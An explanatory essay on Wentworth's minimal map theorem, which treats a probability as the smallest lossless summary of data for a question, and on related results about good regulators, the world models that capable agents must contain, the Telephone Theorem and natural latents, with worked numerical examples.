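# Minimal maps: the least information needed to answer a question or make a decision

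## The smallest summary that answers a yes-or-no question

A minimal map is the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to a chosen question. The idea comes from John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on the online forum LessWrong, and it belongs to information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. In Wentworth's introductory example, Google sends cars around New York City to take a photograph every few feet, then builds a street map from the photographs. The photographs contain far more information than the map, but the map is better for finding how far Times Square is from the Met because it keeps the streets and leaves out the shop signs and parked cars.

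To describe that kind of throwing-out exactly, call the data X, and let a query, q, be a question about the world that a summary must be able to answer. The simplest kind of query has a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is the distance between Times Square and the Met greater than one mile?" The task is to discard as much of X as possible while keeping everything that bears on q. Wentworth's answer is to keep one number, the probability that the answer is yes given X. Wentworth leaves open the other half of map-making, which is how the cars gather the photographs and what ties the photographs to the city.

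Wentworth posed the street-map puzzle in *The Missing Math of Map-Making* on 28 August 2019 and answered it in *Probability as Minimal Map* on 1 September. The LessWrong archive lists "Past Account" as the author of a later post, *Minimal Maps, Semi-Decisions, and Neural Representations*, dated 6 December 2020, though people often credit it to Wentworth. Past Account describes the post as an attempt to "distill the minimal map argument" before deriving neural networks from it. Wentworth extended the argument from answering questions to making decisions in February 2021.

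### Measuring what a summary keeps

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. The formula is H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)), summed over the possible values x. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a variable with four equally likely values has 2. For a query whose answer is yes with probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the answer is certain.

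Mutual information is the average number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that learning another removes. If H(q) is the uncertainty about q and H(q|X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X, then I(q;X) = H(q) − H(q|X). A summary g(X) is lossless for q when I(q;g(X)) = I(q;X). A lossless summary predicts the answer as well as the full data would, which may still be poorly.

The same summary can be written in many notations. A reversible recoding is a relabelling that someone can undo, such as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It doesn't change mutual information, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove. Processing a variable can never add information about something else, so neither the recoding nor undoing it can raise the mutual information, which must therefore stay the same.

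### The theorem and its proof

Let M be P[q|X], the probability of a yes given the data X. M is a function of X alone, so we can compute it without knowing the true answer to q. Wentworth proved that M is lossless and that it is a function of every other lossless summary, so no lossless summary can have lower entropy than M. If another lossless summary is minimal in the same sense, it and M are functions of each other, which makes each a reversible recoding of the other.

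The proof that M is lossless starts from a small lemma, which Wentworth motivates with a story. You work late computing the probability of q from a giant pile of data, arrive at a number p, and go to bed. Overnight the computer dies and the data are gone, but you remember p. What probability should you now give to q? Presumably p, and the algebra agrees. Average over all the data values that might have produced the number you remember:

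P[q | M = p] = Σ P[q | X = x] · P[X = x | M = p].

The second factor is zero for every x that does not yield p. For every other x, the first factor equals p, so we can take p outside the sum. The second factors that remain add up to 1.

So in every possible case, someone who knows only M assigns q the same probability as someone who knows all of X. Both therefore have the same remaining uncertainty about q, h(M), and averaging it over all cases gives H(q|M) = H(q|X). Subtracting both sides from H(q) gives I(q;M) = I(q;X).

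Wentworth generalises this by treating the calculation of M as a circuit with X at one end and M at the other. Wherever the circuit is cut, everything downstream depends on X only through the intermediate results at the cut. Those results are also lossless, because they are enough to calculate M. X and M are themselves such cuts, and M is the smallest.

For that, take any lossless summary and call it G = g(X). The tool is the data processing inequality, I(q;G) ≤ I(q;X), together with the condition for equality. Both come from expanding the information that X and G jointly carry about q in two orders:

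I(q;G) + I(q;X|G) = I(q;X) + I(q;G|X).

The last term is zero because G is a function of X. The inequality follows because information is never negative. If G is lossless, so that I(q;G) = I(q;X), then I(q;X|G) is zero, which means the full data add no information about q once G is known. Therefore P[q|X,G] = P[q|G]. Since X determines G, P[q|X,G] also equals P[q|X]. Hence P[q|X] = P[q|G], and anyone who knows G can compute M.

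A summary cannot do better by adding random noise. The argument depends only on G carrying no information about q beyond what is in X, and this still holds when G is made from X and independent noise, so a randomised lossless summary still determines M.

### A worked example

Suppose X has four equally likely values, which give q these probabilities:

| Value of X | Chance of that value | Probability of q | Label in the minimal map |
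|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The data have 2 bits of entropy. The minimal map merges a and b, which leaves three labels with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and an entropy of 1.5 bits. Before anyone sees the data, q has probability 0.625 and an entropy of 0.954 bits. Seeing either the data or only the label reduces the average uncertainty about q to 0.594 bits, so the label keeps all of the information the data contain about q, which is about 0.36 bits.

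Merging c with a and b as well leaves two labels, "probably yes" (0.8) and "probably no" (0.1), which take up only 0.81 bits. This summary carries about 0.30 bits about q. It is lossy because it no longer distinguishes being fairly sure of a yes from being barely sure. But it is just as good for guessing the answer, because the best guess is right 82.5% of the time with either the full data or the two labels.

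*Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) gives a starker example. An observation takes one of three values. One proves the first of two hypotheses, another proves the second, and the third, which turns up two thirds of the time, is neutral. A summary keeps the two decisive values and replaces the neutral one with a coin flip between them. If the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is right two thirds of the time with either the observation or the summary. But the summary carries only 0.08 bits of information about which hypothesis is true, down from 0.33, because a reader can't tell whether a value is a proof or the result of a coin flip. Keeping all the information is therefore a much stricter requirement than keeping the best guess equally accurate, and which one an agent needs depends on what it has to decide later.

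In the worked example, the minimal map takes 1.5 bits to store but carries only 0.36 bits about q, so a minimal summary can be larger than the information it carries. The answer to a yes-or-no query contains at most 1 bit, but if a thousand equally likely data values each give a different probability of "yes", the minimal map needs about 10 bits because it records that probability exactly. With continuous data, the probability can be any real number between 0 and 1, and storing it exactly could take infinitely many bits. Anyone who builds such a summary will round the probability and accept a small loss. Wentworth also suggests approximate summaries, which lose a little relevant information, for cases where no lossless summary is smaller than the data.

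### More than one query

The theorem extends to several queries. A summary that is lossless for each of q₁ and q₂ determines both P[q₁|X] and P[q₂|X], and this pair of numbers is itself lossless for each query. The minimal map for a list of yes-or-no queries is therefore the list of their probabilities given the data.

Separate probabilities do not determine joint ones. Suppose that under one reading of the data, q₁ and q₂ are equally likely to be both true or both false, and that under another, exactly one of them is true, with even odds on which. Both readings give the pair (0.5, 0.5), so the minimal map merges them, but the probability that both are true is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. A map that has to answer "are both true?" must therefore include that question in its list of queries from the start. To cover every combination of n yes-or-no queries, the summary has to determine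 a whole probability distribution, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 numbers instead of n. In a follow-up post, *How to Throw Away Information*, Wentworth states more generally that for a variable Q with any number of values, the full distribution P[Q|X] is enough to answer any query about Q.

Most of that follow-up is about the reverse problem of discarding everything the data reveal about a variable while keeping as much of the rest as possible. The best summary is then no longer guaranteed to be unique. If you flip two coins, score each 0 or 1, and want to discard whether their sum is odd or even, you can keep either the first coin's result or the second's. Each is 1 bit, the most that anyone can keep, and neither is a recoding of the other. Sometimes the best method also requires randomness. To hide the sum (0, 1 or 2) while keeping half a bit about the coins, you can record which coin came up 1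 if exactly one did, and otherwise record "first" or "second" at random.

### The same result in statistics

Wentworth's post points from the theorem to sufficient statistics, and statisticians had proved the yes-or-no case long before. A statistic is any summary of a sample, and it is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if it keeps all the sample's information about θ. Yao Xie's lecture slides for an information theory course at Duke University give the standard example of a bent coin tossed n times, with an unknown probability θ of heads. The number of heads is sufficient because, once you know there were k of them, every order in which they could have fallen is equally likely, whatever θ is. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Replacing θ with a yes-or-no query gives the definition of a minimal map.

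The closest match comes from medical and social statistics. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) looked for fair comparisons between people who had and had not received a treatment, in studies that didn't assign it at random. Their data, x, are a person's recorded characteristics, and their yes-or-no variable, z, is whether the person received the treatment. The propensity score, e(x), is the probability of treatment given x. They proved that x and z are independent given a summary b(x) if and only if e(x) is a function of b(x), and they call the propensity score the "coarsest" summary with this property. This is both parts of the minimal map theorem, with conditional independence in place of Wentworth's equal mutual information.

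Their proof needs no information theory. For the second part, suppose e(x) is not a function of b(x). Then two people have the same summary but different probabilities of treatment. Even if you know the summary, you learn more about z by knowing which of the two you have, so independence fails. In the worked example, c and a are such a pair if a summary merges them.

The yes-or-no case also helps with an unknown that has many possible values, like the bias of a coin. Verdú traces the definition of a Bayes sufficient statistic to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Given such a statistic, the data and the unknown are conditionally independent for every prior (every starting distribution over the unknown). This definition agrees with the classical one under a regularity condition that any finite or countable family of distributions meets. Verdú then shows that it is enough to test the unknown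 two values at a time. A statistic is sufficient exactly when it is lossless for every question "is it this value or that one?", for every prior over the pair. His proof uses the same double expansion of mutual information as above. He notes that restricting the test to pairs is useful because there is then at most 1 bit to learn, so both mutual informations are finite. If both were infinite, their being equal would no longer guarantee that nothing had been lost.

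So "Probability as Minimal Map" adds an interpretation to mathematics that was already known. Textbooks usually explain a probability as either a degree of belief or a long-run frequency. Wentworth proposes treating it as a representation of the information that some data hold about a question. This interpretation would apply to a mechanical process that makes maps as well as to a person.

### Does the summary contain more than the data?

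A commenter on Wentworth's post objected to that reading. The commenter agreed that P[q|X] leaves out everything irrelevant to q, but pointed out that it also contains the prior probability of q, which didn't come from X. Averaging P[q|X] over the possible values of X, weighted by their probabilities, gives back that prior. A different prior would change every number in the map. The commenter compared the prior to the origin of a coordinate system in physics, which someone has to choose even though nothing in the world determines the choice.

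Wentworth accepted the point ("I basically buy that complaint") but replied that the argument wasn't meant to eliminate priors, since a correct model should have them. The commenter then asked what a prior could be without an agent who holds beliefs, since Wentworth had offered an interpretation that doesn't need such an agent. Someone in the thread suggested frequencies. That works for photographs of streets, which one can imagine counting, but it helps less with a question that comes up only once.

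A good deal survives the objection, though, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let π be the prior probability of q, and let L(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing x if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. Then

P[q | X = x] / (1 − P[q | X = x]) = L(x) · π / (1 − π).

For any π strictly between 0 and 1, the left side rises whenever L(x) rises, so two data values get the same probability exactly when they have the same likelihood ratio. If the likelihoods are fixed, changing the prior changes the probability assigned to each group of data values, but not which values are grouped together. Verdú relies on the same monotonicity and gives the log-likelihood ratio as a sufficient statistic for any two hypotheses.

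In the worked example, the likelihood ratios are 5.4 for a and b, 0.9 for c, and about 0.07 for d. Changing the prior from 0.625 to 0.5 changes the labels from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to roughly 0.84, 0.47 and 0.06. The answer given c goes from "probably yes" to "slightly more likely no", but a and b still share a label, and c and d still have their own. The entropy of the map rises slightly, from 1.5 to 1.55 bits, because the prior also affects how often each data value occurs. The minimal map reduces to a single label only when the prior is exactly 0 or 1, because no data can then change the answer.

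However, this result requires the likelihoods to be fixed, and for a question like the one about Times Square they can depend on the prior. "More than one mile" covers both 1.1 miles and 3 miles, and the photographs would look different in the two cases. The probability of the photographs given a yes is an average over all the distances that count as a yes, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Changing those weights can change the likelihood ratio, and therefore the grouping. The grouping is completely independent of the prior only when "yes" and "no" each stand for one definite hypothesis about how the data arise.

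## What an agent must remember to choose well

An agent that has to act on q, rather than report how likely it is, can often choose well without remembering the exact probability. Suppose the agent in the four-value example will make one even-odds bet on yes or no, winning or losing 1 unit. It only needs to know whether the probability of q is above or below 0.5, so the two labels that were enough for guessing the answer are enough here too.

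A second bet pays 1 unit if q is true and loses 3 if q is false. If q has probability p, the expected gain is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, so the bet is worth taking only when p is above 0.75.

| Value of X | Probability of q | Even-odds bet | Bet that needs more than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.9 | back yes | accept |
| c | 0.6 | back yes | decline |
| d | 0.1 | back no | decline |

If the agent must write its note before it learns which bet is coming, it needs a different label for each of the three rows, and these are the labels of the minimal map. An agent that recorded only "yes is more likely" would also take the second bet after c, which would lower its average gain from that bet from 0.3 units to 0.15.

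Counting bits doesn't settle which of two incomplete notes is better. A note that separates a and b from c and d carries about 0.25 bits about q, less than the 0.30 bits in "yes is likelier". An agent using it still earns the full 0.3 units on the second bet, but is right only 77.5% of the time on the even-odds bet, compared with 82.5% using the other note. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one summary is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone holding the first could turn it into the second by relabelling it or adding noise. Neither two-label note can be turned into the other this way, but the minimal map can be turned into either. *Natural Abstraction* (October 2023) restates and extends Blackwell's theorem.

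### What Conant and Ashby proved

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is a well-known source of the claim that good control requires a model. It comes from cybernetics, an early science of control and communication. In their set-up, a system is in a random state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. With a thermostat, S is the weather, R is the heating and Z is the room temperature. They count a regulator as good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible and doesn't randomise needlessly.

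Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. Shifting that probability to whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution more lopsided and lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (November 2024) works through a case with three equally likely states, in one of which the regulator flips a coin. Removing the coin flip lowers the outcome's entropy from 0.65 bits to zero. An optimal regulator can randomize only between actions with the same outcome, and Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. A good regulator's action is therefore a deterministic function of S.

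That is all they mean by a "model". A regulator that does the same thing in every state satisfies the definition, and so does one that copies S, which it can do because the proof lets it see S directly. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F has a very predictable outcome. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" on any mathematics paper Wentworth had seen.

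Wentworth's first repair lets the regulator see only some data X and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best action after seeing x depends on x only through the posterior distribution P[S|X = x], so the simplest optimal regulator acts as if it had computed the posterior and then discarded the data. But the choice of action can depend on very little of the posterior. The agent with one even-odds bet, for example, needs to know only whether the bet is more likely to win than lose.

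### The two-stage version

Wentworth makes the agent remember more by splitting its information into two rounds. The agent first sees X and stores a summary M. It then sees Y, which determines the game it has to play, and chooses an action using only M and Y. The payoff depends on the action, the game and the state S of the system. Y carries no information about S, so whatever the agent knows about the system must come from M.

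The theorem requires that the agent plays optimally, that M contains as little information as optimal play allows, and that the set of games is rich enough. "Rich enough" means that for every two data values that give different posterior distributions over S, the optimal play differs in at least one game. Wentworth also assumes that the optimal strategy is unique, which shortens the proof, and argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

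After seeing x, the agent in effect commits itself to a plan that lists an action r(y) for every game y. Write U(r, s, y) for the average utility of action r in state s and game y. The value of the plan is

Σ_y P[y] · Σ_s P[s|x] · U(r(y), s, y).

The data value x enters this expression only through P[s|x], so two data values with the same posterior lead to the same problem and the same plan. If two data values have different posteriors, richness guarantees a game in which their plans differ. The agent has only M when the game arrives, so different plans require different values of M.

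The agent therefore needs a different memory for each posterior. Data values with the same posterior must share a memory, because separating them would store information that no plan uses. The memory M is thus a reversible recoding of the posterior distribution over S. This is the minimal map again, derived here from the need to choose well, without requiring a lossless summary.

Whether a set of games is rich enough depends on the data as well as the games. The two bets are rich enough for the four-value example, but they would not be if a fifth data value gave q a probability of 0.8, because the best action in each bet is the same at 0.8 as at 0.9. Adding a bet with a threshold of 0.85 would distinguish them. The number of games matters less than how finely they separate probabilities. An agent facing a thousand even-odds bets on q still needs to remember only a two-way label. A single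 game is rich enough if the agent must state a probability and is penalized by the squared error (counting yes as 1 and no as 0), because the best answer is exactly p.

For any two different posteriors p and p′, there is a game in which they lead to different best choices. A ticket that pays p(s) − p′(s) in state s has a higher expected value under p than under p′, so at a price halfway between the two values, it is worth buying under p but not under p′. It is doubtful whether an agent would ever encounter such tickets in its actual environment.

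The result depends as much on the assumption of minimal storage as on richness. An agent that kept every photograph of New York would also play every game optimally, but its memory would be nothing like a minimal map. Wentworth's version uses storage costs only to choose between agents that already play perfectly. If the price of memory is instead deducted from winnings, the best choice of what to remember can change. For example, if the second bet comes up half the time, keeping 0.9 apart from 0.6 earns 0.075 units per round and takes 0.69 extra bits, so the agent does better to merge them at any price above about 0.11 units per bit.

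### Where the posterior is

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". A commenter disagreed, and made the case at length in *Natural Abstraction*. The proof shows which data values share a memory, but not what that memory looks like. Many different systems lead to the same grouping. If the example's probabilities change from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, the optimal memory can still be the labels 1, 2 and 3, attached to the same data. Someone who found a 2 in the agent's memory could not tell whether it stood for 0.6 or 0.7.

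To fix this, the commenter suggests looking at M together with the agent's optimal strategy. If an agent holding label 2 accepts bets that require up to 0.6 and refuses bets that require more, its choices show that label 2 stands for 0.6. This takes more games than Wentworth's theorem does. The two bets in the table are enough to force three labels, but the agent's choices on them show only that label 2 stands for something between 0.5 and 0.75.

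I would not call this a refutation, since a reversible recoding was all Wentworth proved.

 The key that turns labels back into probabilities exists, but it lies in the part of the agent that turns memories into actions.

### Behaviour and internal structure

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025) distinguishes behavioural theorems, which concern the relation between an agent's inputs and outputs, from structural theorems, which concern what happens in between. Conant and Ashby's result is behavioural, and so is Wentworth's first repair, since an agent could use a lookup table and still act like one that calculates a posterior.

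The post rightly leaves the two-stage theorem out of this category, because M is a variable inside the agent. But the theorem's conclusion about the agent's structure depends on assumptions about that structure. Wentworth assumes a bottleneck between the data and the action, and assumes that the agent passes as little information as possible through it. He notes that two agents can behave identically but have different memories, and only the minimality assumption rules out an agent that stores more than it needs. The theorem also does not specify how the agent computes M. It does not apply to a room thermostat that reads a temperature and acts at once, because the thermostat stores nothing for later.

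The same post shows that the first repair also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, a question Wentworth had left open. This result, too, is about the regulator's behaviour. Such a regulator can't treat each data value separately, because two data values might each lead to an outcome with certainty, but if the outcomes differ, the overall result is still uncertain. The proof instead considers a regulator that randomises between two actions after some x. Its overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other. Mixing two different distributions gives more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the pure policies does better.

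In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop the structural claim to get a more general theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some set of acceptable joint states and never leave that set. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently with what the agent senses. The agent need not act optimally or have minimal memory. The beliefs depend on the interpretation the observer chooses and may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple machines that appear to have no model.

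### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents don't play optimally, and recent work replaces that assumption with a limit on regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and pursues goals made up of as many as n steps. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions given a goal, determines an estimate of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

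√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent whose success rate may be as low as half the best possible, the bound is 0.14 when n is 51 and 0.014 when n is 5,001. The experimenter extracts the estimate by having the agent choose between two incompatible goals, such as seeing the transition happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals indicates roughly how often it "expects" the transition to happen.

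Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this result recovers a model of how the environment responds to actions, rather than of its current state, and does so from the agent's policy rather than its memory. The proof need not assume minimal storage, because the claim is only that the policy contains this information, possibly among other things. Richens and colleagues add that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. They also prove that an agent with only immediate, one-step goals can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

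The guarantee requires low regret on every goal in the proof's test set, which is a demanding condition. In experiments on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee ensured nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

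Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves results for that more realistic case, where regret is low on average and agents may randomise. Longer goals can make the error in Richens and colleagues' bound as small as you like for any δ below 1. Under Nayebi's weaker assumption, part of the error is proportional to the average regret and remains however long the goals are.

The basis of Nayebi's results is a lemma about a single bet. An agent backs one of two sides, whose chances of winning add up to 1. Let m be the margin, the distance of either chance from 0.5, and let w be the probability that the agent backs the worse side. The best possible chance of winning is 0.5 + m, and the agent's is 0.5 + m − 2mw. Measuring regret as the fraction of the best chance that the agent loses gives

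regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

At a probability of 0.9, the margin is 0.4, and an agent with a regret of 0.05 can bet wrong up to about 5.6% of the time. At 0.6, it can bet wrong up to 15% of the time. Below about 0.513, it can bet wrong every time, because the two bets are almost equally good. Low regret therefore constrains an agent only when the probability is not close to 0.5.

From this lemma Nayebi derives a result about memory for agents that see only part of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also treats this case, though according to Nayebi with goals that the agent can still fully observe. Nayebi's result concerns two histories that end in the same observation, and a bet where yes is more likely to win after one history and no after the other,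 with a margin of at least γ each time. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it backs yes with the same probability. Whatever that probability is, its chances of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1, so its average regret on the bet is at least 2γ / (1 + 2γ). For an agent that merges a and d from the example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that comes to 0.44. If merged pairs with bets of this kind make up a tenth of the evaluation, the agent's overall regret is at least 0.044.

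An agent incurs no penalty under the theorem for merging 0.9 with 0.6, since the same side of an even-odds bet on q is better in both cases. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities even though every even-odds bet, on any future event, has the same best answer in both, so perfect play looks the same in each. The probabilities can be estimated from bets with different thresholds, in which the agent chooses between backing an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. The share of thresholds at which it backs the event estimates the event's probability. With K evenly spaced thresholds, the mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten thresholds, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05 if there is no regret and at most 0.15 if the average regret is 0.01.

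Nayebi's last corollary gives four conditions under which two agents' memories are reversible recodings of each other on the histories tested. Both agents must face the same family of bets, and their regret must approach zero. Each memory must also be minimal, meaning that it merges any two histories that give the same verdict on every bet. The verdict is "yes", "no" or "too close to call", depending on the margin γ. Whenever two histories differ in their verdicts, the evaluation must include a bet on which one history calls for a confident "yes" and the other for a confident "no".

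Suppose the four data values are histories and the even-odds bet on q is the only test. With γ at 0.05, the verdict is yes for a, b and c and no for d, so any two minimal agents store the same two-way label, and neither remembers the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. With γ at 0.2, the verdict on c becomes "too close to call", while the verdict on a is still yes. No bet puts a and c on opposite sides, so the last assumption fails and the corollary no longer applies. As in Wentworth's theorem, minimality is a premise. An agent with a complete log of its history could also bet without regret, but no relabelling would turn its log into two labels.

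## Which questions a summary should answer: the link to natural abstractions

Both versions of the theorem start from a given list, of queries in the first version and games in the second. In *Public Static: What is Abstraction?*, a post from June 2020, Wentworth worried about where that list comes from. Any summary counts as a minimal map if you define the queries as whatever it answers.

Suppose the summary f(X) of the New York photographs is whether they show an odd or even number of parked cars, and the query is "Is the number odd?" The photographs determine the answer, so P[q|X] is always 1 or 0, which is f(X) written as a number. The odd-or-even label is therefore the minimal map for that query. We can choose queries in the same way to make any function of the data a minimal map, including the function that keeps every photograph. The theorem can't distinguish useful maps from silly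 ones unless something other than the mapmaker's preference determines the queries.

### Relevance at a distance

Wentworth's remedy is to let the layout of the world fix them. Describe the world as a large number of variables and pick out a chunk of it, X. Set aside the variables close to X, which may depend on its fine details. Everything else is far away, and X is connected to it only through the variables in between. Noise in those variables wipes out most of what X could have told you about distant things. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if it gives the same predictions as X for every far-away variable Y:

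P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)].

The smallest summary that passes this test is the minimal map whose queries are the questions about distant things.

Wentworth's usual example, which appears in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), is a sealed box of gas. The low-level state X is the position and velocity of every molecule, or roughly 10²³ numbers for a litre of air. "Far away" can mean far away in time, so the queries here are about the gas an hour from now. The molecules collide chaotically, and a tiny uncertainty about one soon spreads to all the others. The collisions can't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, so only those three numbers are still useful for predicting the gas an hour later. They are the summary, and the temperature, density and pressure follow from them.

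Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed Wentworth's work in March 2023, explains the appeal of this example by asking for the velocity of molecule number 57 after a long time. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could find the answer by simulation. Everyone else, however clever, ends up with the same probability distribution, which depends only on the average energy. No slightly more detailed quantity would let a smarter predictor do a little better. If concepts like "tree" and "window" were like energy in this respect, very different minds would have good reason to share them.

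### What the hypothesis claims

That hope is the natural abstraction hypothesis. In Wentworth's version, most human concepts are summaries of what is relevant far away, and "a wide range of cognitive architectures" converge on approximately the same ones. The hypothesis therefore makes claims about the size of the summaries, about different learners and about people.

The minimal map theorem doesn't support the claim that the summaries are much smaller than the systems they describe, because even the smallest possible summary can be enormous. Wentworth instead argues that science could not work the way it does unless small summaries were common. He once called the claim basically proven. In a long review of the theory in March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that his theorems don't address the size of a summary, and he agreed that he had overstated the case.

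The theorem does support a conditional form of the claim about learners. Two learners with the same data, probabilities and queries will have equivalent summaries if each keeps everything relevant and nothing more. Nayebi's result about agents' memories has the same conditional form. The evidence is mixed on whether real learners come close to meeting those conditions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to the success of merging separately trained neural networks as a sign that the networks represent things in similar ways. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks trained on a small algebraic task learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order.

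The claim about human concepts is entirely empirical. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear it. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but weaker evidence that a mind with a different body or history would share them.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's remedy relies on noise destroying most information over a distance. His 2021 Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line, describes the information that survives. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each of which depends only on the one before.

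Suppose the message is the result of a fair coin flip and each player passes on the wrong result 1% of the time. The first listener receives 0.92 bits of information about the original, the tenth 0.56 bits and the hundredth about 0.01. In general, the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can't increase as n grows, by the data processing inequality, and it can't be negative. It therefore approaches a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost no information.

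If a step loses nothing, Mₙ₊₁ is a lossless summary of Mₙ for questions about M₀, and a lossless summary gives the same probabilities as the data behind it. Hence, with probability 1,

P[M₀ | Mₙ] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁].

Each side is the minimal map of one message, with the original message as the query. Wentworth uses a lemma from the minimal map proof to show that these maps carry all the information that survives. Information that lasts must therefore be carried by some quantity that every step preserves exactly, as collisions preserve energy.

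Information only has to be preserved exactly in the limit, so some less obvious cases also qualify. For example, someone could cut two pieces of string to match a first piece, throw the first away, cut two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of about 1 mm in every cut. No single string reliably records the original length, but the average length changes less with each generation because the errors of more cuts cancel out. The variance of the average (in square millimetres) grows by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and never exceeds 1, so the original length can be recovered to within about 1 mm after any number of generations. If each string had only one copy, the typical error after a hundred generations would be 10 mm.

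A commenter on the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to saying that a posterior distribution is a sufficient summary and that you can't keep losing information forever. That is a little harsh, but the commenter also correctly noticed that the theorem concerns summaries of distant messages that predict the original one, whereas an abstraction is a summary of something nearby that predicts distant things.

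Chan, Lang and Jenner objected to the infinite limit. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise. Most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances, which the theorem doesn't cover. Soares raised the same objection to a related theorem of Wentworth's, which needs infinitely many variables, but the world has only finitely many windows. Soares thought the research direction was good but the results were oversold. Wentworth agreed about the limit and admitted to having underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

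### Natural latents

Wentworth published an answer to the finite case at the end of 2023. The post, *Natural Latents*, sets out the mathematics and describes the handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously". The 2025 paper of the same name develops this work into a result about translation between minds.

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

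The answer depends on two properties of a latent variable. A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know it, which means it accounts for everything they have in common. A latent is *redundant* if you can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A natural latent has both properties. For two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it in either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

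Their main theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. The exact case has a short proof. Let Λ be the mediating latent and R the redundant one, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both of these equal R, so R is independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if R has a single value once Λ is known, so Λ determines R.

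If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it as long as his mediates. If hers is not redundant, she has no such guarantee, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Each of these mediates trivially, and only a redundant latent is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

If X₁ is the data and X₂ is the query, a natural latent is the minimal map of X₁ for questions about X₂. It is a lossless summary of X₁ for that query, and any other lossless summary mediates between X₁ and X₂ and therefore determines the natural latent. By the same argument, the natural latent is also the minimal map of X₂ for questions about X₁. We don't need a separate list of queries, because each part of the world is the query for the other.

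However, an exact natural latent exists only when those two minimal maps are recodings of each other, which is rare. Even a single step of the telephone game has no exact natural latent, because each bit is its own minimal map and the two bits disagree 1% of the time.

Approximation is therefore important. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This is the kind of finite example with a definite error that the critics had asked for in 2023,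 though a coin is much simpler than a window.

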